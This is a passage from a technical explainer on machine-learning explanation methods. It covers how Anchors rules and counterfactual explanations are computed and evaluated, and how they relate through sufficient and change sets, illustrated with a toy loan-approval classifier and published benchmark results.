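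The chosen rule may still fall short of τ, so the algorithm continues sampling until the rule's whole confidence interval is above or below τ. How long this takes depends on how close the true precision is to τ. If a rule had a precision of exactly 0.95, the chance of 59 agreeing samples in a row would be just under 5%, so in a simple test 59 agreements and no exceptions would be enough to accept it. Distinguishing a precision of 0.96 from 0.95 takes more than a thousand samples. (KL-LUCB needs somewhat more than a simple test, because it compares many rules at once.)

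Anchors uses a *beam search*, which keeps the best B rules from each round and extends all of them, because a search that kept only one rule per round could never undo a bad choice. The original beam width B is 10. When a rule passes the precision test and has the highest coverage so far, the algorithm stores it and discards every candidate whose coverage is no higher. Those candidates can't lead to a rule with more coverage, because adding conditions never increases coverage.

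For Applicant A, "history not good" passes in the first round with a coverage of 1/2. Every rule with two conditions has a coverage of 1/4, so the search ends without testing them. For Applicant B, no single condition passes. In the second round, "income not high and savings not high" passes, and the search discards the only longer rule because its coverage is 1/8.

Ribeiro and colleagues' explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes each. Explanations take longer for large models because each call to the classifier is slow. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used the method to explain how Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, judged the sentiment of film reviews. Each review took 513 seconds on average.

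When their faster version explains an input unlike those in its memory, it also stores a half-finished rule with a precision of only about 0.8. For a similar input later, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new input (for example, "best" becomes "nice"), then adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. This reduced the average time for Llama 3 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. The rules became slightly worse, with average length rising from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions and coverage falling from 0.10 to 0.09. For smaller models, including random forests and an image classifier, the method was only about twice as fast, because calls to these models take up less of the total time.

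### Where the altered inputs come from

For tables, Anchors fixes the features that the rule mentions and takes the rest of each row from a dataset. Consider again the population in which high income and high savings always go together. To test "income not high" for B, we draw a random applicant and set the income to low. Half of the altered applicants have high savings, and half of those have a good history, so the bank approves a quarter of the altered applicants and the precision is 3/4.

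If we drew only from applicants who really have a low income, none would have high savings. The bank would refuse them all, so the precision would be 1 and B's anchor would need only one condition instead of two. Strictly speaking, the precision formula requires sampling this way because it conditions on the rule, whereas overwriting a random row is marginal replacement. Both versions of the anchor are correct for the population they were tested on, but only the shorter one was tested on applicants who exist.

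Continuous features need an extra step, because almost nobody has an income of exactly 38,412. Anchors sorts such values into bins, often quartiles or deciles, and a condition then requires a value in the same bin. But the classifier's cutoff may fall inside a bin. Suppose a bank gives loans to everyone who earns at least 40,000 and refuses everyone else, and one bin runs from 35,000 to 45,000. If incomes are spread evenly within the bin, half of the people in it get a loan. No rule can then reach a precision of 0.95 for a refused applicant who earns 38,412, even if it mentions every feature. According to Alibi's documentation, the software then returns the best rule it has found, although it misses the threshold. A user should therefore check the reported precision before relying on the rule.

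For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with a similar meaning, so the altered sentences are fairly natural. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) points out that the 2018 paper's released code instead gives each word outside the rule a 50% chance, by default, of being replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. The code also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and there is often no collection of texts to measure it on. Alibi offers a third method, in which a language model chooses the replacement words.

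### Which words end up in the anchor

Lopardo and colleagues worked out mathematically what Anchors selects for classifiers simple enough that we know the right answer. They studied an idealised version that tests every possible rule, keeps the shortest of those with a precision of at least 0.95, and picks the most precise of these. The input to their classifiers is a list of a document's word counts, with more weight on words that occur in few documents.

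Some of the results are reassuring. If the classifier ignores a word, the idealised version of the algorithm never includes it in an anchor, though the released code sometimes does. If the classifier adds up a weight for each word, the anchor contains only words that favour the decision, starting with those whose weights are largest after adjusting for rarity.

More worryingly, an anchor can leave out a word that the classifier requires. Take a classifier that calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor is both words, as we would hope. But suppose the review contains "very" five times. If we fix only "good", each "very" has a 50% chance of being removed, so the chance that all five are removed is 1/32. The rule "good" alone then has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97, which is above the threshold, so the explanation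 omits "very". With four occurrences, the precision would be 15/16, or about 0.94, and the anchor would keep both words. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released code 100 times on each version and found that "very" dropped out as predicted, with some random variation.

So the anchor leaves out "very", a word the classifier requires for a positive label, because the reviewer used it so often. The classifier never labels a review positive if it contains "good" but not "very", yet a reader of the anchor would naturally conclude that any review containing "good" is almost certain to be labeled positive. The stated precision is correct only for altered copies of this review.

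Lopardo and colleagues also compared the released code's output with their prediction for weighted-sum classifiers on three sets of reviews. They measured the overlap between the words the code returned and the predicted words, where 1 means that the two sets are identical. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for film reviews. When they included only reviews with a classifier confidence score below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. They attribute this to the fact that a confident decision survives almost any change to the review, so many short rules pass the test and the code returns more or less any of them. Neural networks showed a similar pattern when the researchers ranked words by how strongly the output responds to each one.

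### Early results on tables

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three datasets that later studies have reused. The classifiers predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), whether a released prisoner will be arrested again (recidivism), and whether a loan will go bad (Lending Club). One lending anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for the prediction "bad loan". An anchor for the prediction "re-arrested" included the conditions "male" and "black", and the researchers concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions.

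They then simulated a user who sees one anchor and applies it to every case in a separate test set that satisfies the rule. These are the average precision and coverage, in per cent:

| Classifier | Adult | Recidivism | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.6 / 10.7 | 95.8 / 6.8 | 99.7 / 28.6 |
| Boosted trees | 96.2 / 9.7 | 94.8 / 4.8 | 99.3 / 28.4 |
| Neural network | 95.6 / 7.6 | 93.4 / 1.1 | 96.7 / 16.6 |

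The precision is close to or above the 95% target in all nine cases. Measuring it on the test set is a better test than checking the rule on more altered inputs, because the test set's inputs are real. A simulated user who applied LIME explanations to every case was right only 66% to 81% of the time. The paper also includes a study with 26 human users.

Coverage is much less impressive. For the neural network on the recidivism data, an average anchor applied to about one person in 90. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users a set of anchors that overlap as little as possible. For the boosted trees on the same data, ten such anchors covered about half the cases. Such a set is more useful to a developer who wants an overview of the model than to a person who wants to understand one decision.

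Coverage is lowest near the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man in the Adult data whom the classifier gave a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, just above the threshold. His anchor needed nine conditions: his country, capital losses, race, relationship, marital status, age group, sex, education and occupation. The data recorded only twelve features, so the rule does little more than describe him. It does show that the decision was close, but the researchers concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case. This is a weakness for lending, where people who narrowly miss a loan have good reason to ask for an explanation.

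### Checking the stated precision

Unlike most explanation methods, Anchors gives a number for how reliable each explanation is, and other researchers have checked that number. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network whose weights are all either −1 or 1, which allows it to be translated into a logical formula. They added the anchor to the formula and used a program to estimate how many inputs satisfy the anchor and how many of those get the same decision as the input being explained. The second number divided by the first is the anchor's precision over all combinations of feature values.

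They did this for 300 inputs from each of the same three datasets. The precision reported for the anchors averaged about 0.99. The precision found by counting was lower, on average by 0.13 for the lending data, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for Adult. When the researchers counted only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

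Anchors may have estimated precision well despite these gaps, because the count gives every combination of values the same weight, including people who could hardly exist, whereas Anchors draws from rows of real data. In the loan example, where income and savings are linked, "income not high" has a precision of 1 among real applicants but 3/4 over all combinations. The results are therefore compatible with Anchors' good performance on real test cases in 2018, but they show that a stated precision of 0.99 can be far too optimistic for inputs unlike the data.

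The same caution applies to the results of Koriche and colleagues, who used a constraint solver to find rules with at most five conditions. On all 25 datasets, the solver's rules had fewer exceptions than those from Anchors. On a credit approval dataset, the average error was 12% for the solver and 97% for Anchors. But they tested the rules on random combinations of yes-or-no features, many of which presumably match no real case. They also found that the rule from Anchors sometimes predicted a different class from the one it was supposed to explain, which accounts for some of the worst results. Anchors took less than a second per explanation, while the solver often used its full limit of 60 seconds.

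*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) used formal verification to check whether explanations held without exception. At most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and another fast method did. Anchors isn't designed to meet this stricter standard, since a τ of 0.95 allows exceptions, but a user who reads an anchor as a guarantee will often be wrong.

A comparison in *ReasonX* (2026) is harder to dismiss on these grounds. ReasonX fits a decision tree to imitate the classifier, then reads rules off the tree. Averaged over 100 test cases, its rules had higher precision and coverage than those from Anchors, and ReasonX was 10 to 100 times faster. Anchors produced shorter rules, however, and always returned one, whereas ReasonX can fail to produce a rule if its tree's confidence for the case is too low.

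### Conflicting anchors

Two applicants who received different decisions get different anchors, and a third person may satisfy both, in which case one rule predicts a refusal and the other an approval. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely, because anchors are so precise and because their procedure for choosing a set of anchors favours rules that don't overlap.

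High precision limits how often two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same person. Suppose one rule applies to 1,000 applicants and the bank refuses 950 of them, while another applies to 1,000 applicants and the bank approves 950. Anyone who satisfies both rules is an exception to one of them. Each rule has only 50 exceptions, so at most 100 people can satisfy both, a tenth of each group. If both rules have a precision of 1, no one can satisfy both, which is why the anchors in the loan example never conflict.

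In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the 2018 experiments and looked for conflicts among all the anchors for the validation data. They found conflicts for every model on every dataset. The table gives the conflicting pairs as a percentage of all pairs of anchors that predict different decisions.

| Classifier | Recidivism | Lending | Adult |
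|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |

Even the lowest figure, 0.25%, is 65 conflicting pairs, and each classifier for the Adult data had more than 2,500. However, Siala and colleagues counted a pair as conflicting if any possible input could satisfy both rules, even if no such person appeared in the data. Their program ruled out inputs with two values for one feature, such as two different ages, but allowed unlikely combinations of different features. The share of real people who would receive contradictory rules could therefore be much smaller. Siala and colleagues also included every anchor, while Ribeiro and colleagues' second reason concerned only a selected set.

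Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models tend to have a lower percentage of conflicting pairs, but their own lending results don't fit this well. Logistic regression was correct on 83.5% of test cases, almost the same as the best model, yet had by far the highest percentage of conflicting pairs. The neural network was the least accurate of the four models and had the lowest percentage.

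If a conflict occurs, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising τ. With τ at 0.99, two conflicting rules with equal coverage could share at most 2% of their cases instead of 10%. But a higher threshold also makes the rules longer, as the tests in *ReasonX* confirmed, and longer rules apply to fewer people.

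## What does a counterfactual explanation say about a prediction?

A counterfactual explanation describes an input that gets a different decision, whereas an anchor covers inputs that get the same decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that anybody affected by an automated decision be given a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000.

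Many counterfactual statements can be true of the same applicant. The bank might also have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £90,000, or had a different job and a longer credit history. Philosophers who study counterfactuals often consider the possible worlds closest to our own, and Wachter and colleagues adopted this idea. Their ideal explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant's file that would have led the bank to grant the loan.

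### What the explanation promises

The central claim of a counterfactual explanation is exact and easy to check. Anyone with access to the classifier can enter the altered file and see whether the decision changes. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that counterfactuals are therefore always true of the model, whereas LIME only approximates it. (Whether a person who acts on the explanation will get the loan is a separate question, since the bank may have changed its model by then.)

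However, the claim covers only one altered file, with all the other features unchanged. Because a classifier can learn an irregular rule, the claim doesn't guarantee a loan at £50,000, although most people would assume it does.

A counterfactual explanation also doesn't show how much each feature mattered. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, imagine a Mr Jones who earns $32,000 and has a 75% probability of default according to the bank's model. He would get the loan with a salary of $35,000, or with a salary of $33,000 and more than five years in his job. Neither counterfactual shows what each feature contributed to the 75% or how the features interact. Years of employment might matter only for people who earn less than $34,000, for example. White and d'Avila Garcez consider a counterfactual incomplete without this information,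 so their method adds a regression equation fitted to the model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's.

### The two loan applicants

The loan classifier approves only three files, so we can list every counterfactual for Applicants A and B and count the changes each one requires.

| Approved file | Changes for Applicant A | Changes for Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| good history, high income | 2 | 1 |
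| good history, high savings | 2 | 1 |
| good history, high income, high savings | 3 | 2 |

Applicant A needs a good payment history plus either a high income or high savings. Applicant B already has a good history and needs only a high income or high savings. The nearest approved files are the same for both applicants, but B needs one fewer change to match them.

Each applicant has two explanations that are equally good by number of changes. If the bank tells B only about income, B may spend years trying to earn more without knowing that higher savings would have been enough. B's explanation also leaves out payment history, because B's history doesn't need to change. B could easily conclude that a high income is enough for a loan, but A would be refused even with a high income.

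### Searching for a nearby input

We can't list every possible input to a real classifier, so Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input x′, y′ is the output we want, and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. λ sets the balance between them. Wachter and colleagues repeatedly solve the problem and increase λ until the output is close enough to y′.

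The loan classifier shows why λ has to increase. Let the distance be the number of changed features, and let y′ be 1, for approval. If we change nothing in B's file, the output is 0 and the total is λ. If we change income, the output is 1 and the total is 1. For A, the total is also λ if we change nothing, but it is 2 if we make the two necessary changes. With λ at 1.5, the minimum is a correct counterfactual for B, but for A it is the unchanged file. With any λ above 2, the minimum is a correct counterfactual for both.

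Even then, a search that changes one feature at a time gets stuck at A's own file. No single change leads to approval, so each one raises the total from λ to λ + 1. The file is a *local minimum*, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. If a search for A starts from the file with all three features, it can drop either income or savings and reach one of the two nearest counterfactuals. Results from different runs can also serve as alternative explanations.

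They ran the search with Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. Adam needs the model's gradient (how the output responds to tiny changes in each input), which an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs would have to estimate. Mothilal and colleagues' method also needs the gradient, and they listed a version for fully black-box models as future work.

### Measuring distance

The nearest counterfactual depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the bank would approve an applicant if they earned £2,000 more or were 10 years older. If we measure distance by adding up the differences, the change in age is far smaller, 10 against 2,000. If we record income in thousands of pounds, the change in income is smaller, 2 against 10, so the explanation changes even though the applicant and the classifier are the same.

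Wachter and colleagues solve this by dividing each difference by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

To calculate the MAD, we find the median, then each person's distance from it, then the median of those distances. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000, and the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000, so the MAD is £10,000. The MAD would be the same if the richest applicant earned £1 million. If the MAD of age is 8 years, the lengths of the changes in income and age are 0.2 and 1.25 respectively, whatever units we use.

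The formula adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones because this tends to produce *sparse* counterfactuals, which change only a few features. Suppose an applicant needs a total improvement of 2 MADs, and two features are equally effective. With squared differences, changing one feature by 2 MADs gives a distance of 4, while changing both by 1 MAD gives a distance of 2, so the search spreads the change across both features. With absolute differences, both options have a distance of 2, and if one feature is even slightly more effective, changing that feature alone gives the smallest distance.

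Wachter and colleagues showed how much this matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. For one student whose predicted grade was slightly above average, they asked what would have made the prediction exactly average.

| | Earlier grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's actual record | 3.1 | 39.0 |
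| Counterfactual, squared differences, no scaling | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Counterfactual, squared differences, scaled by spread | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Counterfactual, absolute differences divided by MAD | 3.1 | 34.0 |

Without scaling, the search mainly changed the grade average, which has a much smaller range than the LSAT score. For two other students, it produced impossible grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

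The search also gave some students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data have only 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran it once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. For both black students in their table, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students didn't change race, but that isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a nearest counterfactual shows only some of the features a decision depends on.

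Dividing by the MAD makes features comparable, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to change. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of education, where getting a new degree takes a lot of work however common degrees are in the data. They count any change to a categorical feature as 1, and they let users assign their own weights. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the many methods that followed differ mainly in how they define closeness. Some minimise the number of changed features, while others allow more changes as long as the total change is small.

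### Several counterfactuals at once

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may require something they can't do. Random restarts don't reliably provide a choice, because many runs can end at the same point. Mothilal and colleagues developed a method called DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which searches for a whole set of k counterfactuals together. It minimises

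average output loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

The output loss is zero once the score exceeds the threshold by a margin, which for a threshold of 0.5 means a score of about 0.73. If the loss instead measured the distance to a score of 1, the search would keep raising an applicant's income long after the bank would have approved the loan.

DiCE measures the diversity of a set of counterfactuals as the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1 / (1 + the distance between two counterfactuals). For a set of two, this equals 1 − 1 / (1 + D)², where D is the distance between them. Two identical counterfactuals have a diversity of 0. For Applicant B, "high income" and "high savings" lead to files that differ in two features, so their diversity is 8/9. "High income" and "high income and high savings" lead to files that differ in one feature, so their diversity is 3/4. The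 first pair is also closer to B's file on average, so it scores higher on both diversity and proximity, and B would learn about both options.

After the search, DiCE can reduce the number of changed features in its counterfactuals. It restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 test inputs from each of four datasets, including LendingClub loans. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten per input. Methods without the diversity term often produced duplicates. But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs, since a varied set can't consist only of the nearest points.

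Some counterfactuals would be of little use to the person concerned. In the Adult data, the model predicted that a 22-year-old single woman with a high school education would earn no more than $50,000. One of DiCE's counterfactuals was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. The model's prediction does change for that input, but the man differs from her in age, sex, marital status and education.

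### Counterfactuals that a person could reach

Such results led researchers to add further requirements. According to *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), early methods required only that the decision change (*validity*) and that the change to the input be small (*proximity*). Later methods also aim for *sparsity* (few features should change), *plausibility* (the altered input should resemble real cases) and *actionability* (only features that people can change should change). Furman and colleagues measure sparsity by the share of features that change. For plausibility, they train a separate model of the data and calculate how probable the altered input is under it.

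Actionability is the easiest to enforce when someone can list the unchangeable features. DiCE accepts such a list, and limits such as a maximum income. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines strict rules from users with softer ones that its method infers from the data by causal analysis.

Features also affect one another, so a list of permitted changes is not enough. For example, a person gets older while earning a doctorate. Mothilal and colleagues checked DiCE's counterfactuals for the Adult data against two rules: a higher degree requires a higher age, and nobody can lose a degree. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education broke a rule. Mothilal and colleagues removed these counterfactuals after the search, but noted that applying the rules during the search would be more efficient. Research on causal *recourse* (actions by which a person could obtain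 a different decision) also models the consequences of an action, so that a change in education also changes age and perhaps income.

Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model. They argued that an accurate one is very hard to build, and that people can also use counterfactuals to look for errors in their files. If a clerk has mistyped an applicant's income, correcting it doesn't change the applicant's savings, so it makes sense to treat the two as independent. This makes less sense for someone who plans to earn more, because a higher income may also increase their savings.

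Plausibility can conflict with the other requirements. In the earlier population, where high income and high savings always go together, B's nearest counterfactuals, a high income alone or high savings alone, describe people who don't exist. The only plausible counterfactual changes both features, so it is twice as far away, and B has one option instead of two. *PAR* (2026) likewise reports that more plausible counterfactuals are often further from the original. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that more plausible counterfactuals were often less diverse, especially where features were strongly related.

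A method called FACE uses real cases from the training data as counterfactuals instead of inventing them. As *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes it, FACE links training cases that are close to one another into a network, removes links that break the user's rules, and lengthens links that pass through regions with few cases. It then looks for the shortest path from the applicant to a case with the desired decision, and each step along that path is also a real case. One common implementation stores a table with an entry for every pair of cases, so 100,000 applicants would require ten billion entries.

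But the cases along the path are different people, so one person might not be able to follow it. The original paper, *FACE* (2019), didn't test how well its counterfactuals match the changes people actually make, and left that for future work.

### Unjustified counterfactuals

A counterfactual can also depend on a quirk of the classifier. Classifiers classify every possible input, including those unlike anything in the training data, and some of these decisions are close to arbitrary. Suppose a model refuses nearly everyone with an income around £30,000, but approves a narrow band between £30,200 and £30,300 that contained no training cases. For a refused applicant who earns £30,000, the nearest counterfactual is an income of £30,200. This counterfactual is true of the model, but it doesn't reflect anything the model learned about borrowers.

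Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual *unjustified*. A counterfactual is *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classified correctly, without crossing the decision boundary. In the example, the narrow band contains no training case, and every path out of it passes through refusals.

To find out how common such pockets are, Laugel and colleagues found the nearest correctly classified training case with the other decision for each test input. They randomly sampled points no farther from the input than that case, kept those with the other decision, and grouped points linked by a chain of close neighbors. They counted a group's points as unjustified if no chain connected the group to a correctly classified training case, even after they extended the search outward.

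Between 29% and 81% of the test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. The recidivism data had the highest figure, and on average 27% of the counterfactuals sampled there were unjustified. Some classifiers can't have this problem. Logistic regression, for example, divides the inputs with a single straight boundary, so neither side has isolated pockets.

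They then tested three existing search methods on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods returned a justified counterfactual in 63% to 100% of cases. The lower end of this range, which Laugel and colleagues emphasise, comes from a small dataset of iris flowers. On the recidivism data, the figures were 94% to 98%. So the searches usually didn't end up in a pocket, although pockets were common near these inputs.

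Justification is also a weaker requirement than plausibility. A justified counterfactual can be far from any real case, as long as the decision stays the same along the whole path between them. With logistic regression, a 12-year-old with an income of a million pounds could be a justified counterfactual.

### The nearest counterfactual and the one the search found

Checking that a counterfactual is valid takes one query, but checking that no nearer one exists is much harder. Günther and colleagues therefore distinguish *strong* counterfactuals, which are the nearest inputs with a different decision, from *weak* ones, which are any inputs with a different decision. Practical methods usually guarantee only the weak kind. For Applicant B, "high income and high savings" is a weak counterfactual. It is valid, but B might take it to mean that both are necessary. A reader can also infer more about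 the rest of the model from a strong counterfactual, because it implies that the decision stays the same for every closer input.

*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) groups 27 methods for finding counterfactuals by how they search. Methods that translate the classifier into equations or logical formulas can guarantee the nearest counterfactual, but their running time can grow exponentially for large datasets or deep models. Methods that follow the gradient are fast but may end at unrealistic inputs. Methods that only observe the classifier's output for different inputs work with any classifier, but they need many queries and can't guarantee the nearest counterfactual. Other methods fit a simpler model around the input and search that instead, so the result depends on how closely the simpler model matches the classifier there.

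*ReasonX*, which imitates the classifier with a decision tree, belongs to this last group. Its developers compared it with DiCE on 100 test cases from the Adult data. The table shows the results for a tree of depth 5 and for DiCE with five counterfactuals per case. The distance shown is the average to the nearest counterfactual that each method found.

| Method and restriction | Cases with a result | Distance | Seconds per case |
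|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, no restriction | 100% | 0.821 | 0.60 |
| ReasonX, no restriction | 96% | 0.047 | 0.29 |
| DiCE, race and sex fixed | 100% | 0.532 | 1.68 |
| ReasonX, race and sex fixed | 96% | 0.047 | 0.26 |

For comparison, Anchors took about 0.3 seconds per case on the same data. ReasonX's counterfactuals were more than ten times closer to the original case than DiCE's, and it found them faster. DiCE always returned a result, while ReasonX failed when its tree didn't match the classifier well enough.

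The table also contains evidence that DiCE didn't find the nearest counterfactuals. Fixing race and sex only removes candidates, so it can't bring the nearest counterfactual any closer. Yet fixing them reduced DiCE's average distance from 0.821 to 0.532, so DiCE must have missed much closer counterfactuals when it was free to change race and sex. DiCE also aims for diversity, so a test of distance alone puts it at a disadvantage.

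*ReasonX*'s distances also need some caution. They are the shortest distances that change the tree's decision, and the tree agreed with the classifier on 95% of cases overall. The nearest counterfactuals lie at the tree's boundary, where even a slight mismatch with the classifier matters, so some may not change the classifier's decision. ReasonX can estimate how often this happens, but the comparison with DiCE doesn't include that figure.

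Distances can be misleading when a method returns invalid counterfactuals. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports a proximity score of 0.917 for DiCE, slightly better than its own method's 0.900. But only a third of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the diagnosis, while all of the other method's did. The failed ones scored well because they barely differed from the original input.

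DiCE did much better in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). All its counterfactuals for two credit datasets were valid, although the share fell as low as 68% for hospital triage data. Furman and colleagues warn that such differences may come from how researchers prepare the data, train the classifier and define the measures, rather than from the search methods. Their benchmark therefore runs 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data preparation, classifiers and measures.

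## When must the three explanations agree, and why can they differ?

The bank refused Applicants A and B under the same rule, approve = history AND (income OR savings). The three methods explain the two refusals as follows.

| | Applicant A (poor history, low income, low savings) | Applicant B (good history, low income, low savings) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | history −5/24, income −2/24, savings −2/24 | history +5/24, income −7/24, savings −7/24 |
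| Anchor | history not good | income not high and savings not high |
| Nearest counterfactuals | good history and high income; good history and high savings | high income; high savings |

According to A's anchor, a poor payment history is enough for a refusal. A's low income and low savings are together enough too, so a good payment history alone wouldn't get A a loan. This is why A's anchor and counterfactuals seem to conflict.

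For B, the anchor and the counterfactuals involve only income and savings, yet B's good history has a Shapley value of +5/24. A reader comparing the three explanations might wonder whether B's history affected the decision.

### Sufficient sets and change sets

A *sufficient set* is a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if it stops being sufficient when we remove any one of its features. A *change set* is a set of features that we can alter to get a different decision while the rest stay fixed. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a change set.

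*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) proposed minimal sufficient sets as explanations of a classifier's decisions. If an anchor has no exceptions among all possible inputs, its features form a sufficient set. A counterfactual explanation gives a change set and the new values for those features.

| | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
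|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | {history}; {income, savings} | {history, income}; {history, savings} |
| Applicant B | {income, savings} | {income}; {savings} |

Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every change set. The present values of the features in a sufficient set guarantee the decision, so flipping it requires changing at least one of those features. Altering only the features in a change set can flip the decision, so every change set must include at least one feature from the sufficient set.

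The table is consistent with this. A's minimal sufficient set {history} overlaps with both of A's change sets, and its other one, {income, savings}, shares income with one change set and savings with the other. B's only minimal sufficient set contains both of B's change sets.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal change set, and the same is true with the two kinds swapped. The proof relies on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults, but the main step is short. A set is sufficient exactly when altering the features outside it can't flip the decision, which means those outside features are not a change set. If a set shares a feature with every change set, the features outside it can't be a change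 set, so the set must be sufficient.

Anyone with a complete list of one kind can therefore work out the other without using the classifier again. Shih and colleagues' example of university admissions is large enough to show this. Their classifier considers whether a student has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. It admits a student with all four. According to their table of decisions, that student has three minimal sufficient sets:

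- work experience and grades
- first application, exam and grades
- work experience, first application and exam

No single feature belongs to all three sets, so losing one feature never leads to a rejection. Of the six possible pairs, five share a feature with each of the three sets, and losing any of these five leads to a rejection. The exception is first application and exam, because neither is in the set made up of work experience and grades. As the table shows, the classifier still admits a student who lacks only those two features.

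Even one exact anchor can show part of what must change. Poor history is enough to refuse A, so every change that gets A a loan must include history. The anchor doesn't show what else has to change.

It also follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set, a result that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states separately. Researchers in this area call these features *relevant* to the decision and all others *irrelevant*. All three features are relevant to A's refusal. B's payment history is irrelevant, because the bank would refuse anyone with B's income and savings, whatever their payment history.

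### Why real anchors and counterfactuals can break the rule

Anchors usually allow some exceptions. With a precision threshold of 0.7, "income not high" is an acceptable anchor for B. B's counterfactual "high savings" changes only savings, so the two explanations have no feature in common. The counterfactual applicant still has a low income but gets the loan, and is therefore one of the anchor's exceptions.

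If a valid counterfactual satisfies all of an anchor's conditions, the anchor has at least one exception. To check this for numerical features, we have to compare the counterfactual's values with the anchor's conditions instead of just comparing feature names, because a counterfactual can change an applicant's income and still leave it within the anchor's range.

A sampled anchor can also miss exceptions by chance. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies sets of features that preserve the decision with high probability. These sets have their own duality with sets of features that change the decision with more than a certain probability. An ordinary counterfactual, by contrast, needs only one altered input with a different decision, however rare.

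The two explanations can also differ because they consider different inputs. In the population where high income and high savings always go together, B's low income is enough for a refusal, and so are B's low savings, but B has to change both to get a loan. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {income} and {savings}, and the only minimal change set is {income, savings}, the reverse of the original table. The duality still holds if both explanations consider only real applicants. But if we test the anchor on real applicants and allow invented ones in the counterfactual search, we can get the anchor "income not high" and the counterfactual "high savings", which have no feature in common.

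A different problem arises when a heuristic search for counterfactuals returns a change set that isn't minimal or misses some that are. Suppose a search returns "high income and high savings" for B. This change set isn't minimal, though it still overlaps with every sufficient set. If we took it for the complete list of minimal change sets, we would wrongly conclude that low income alone guarantees a refusal. We would make the same mistake if the search returned only "high income". The overlap holds for any valid pair of explanations, but deriving one kind from the other requires the full list of minimal sets.

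### Shapley values for irrelevant features

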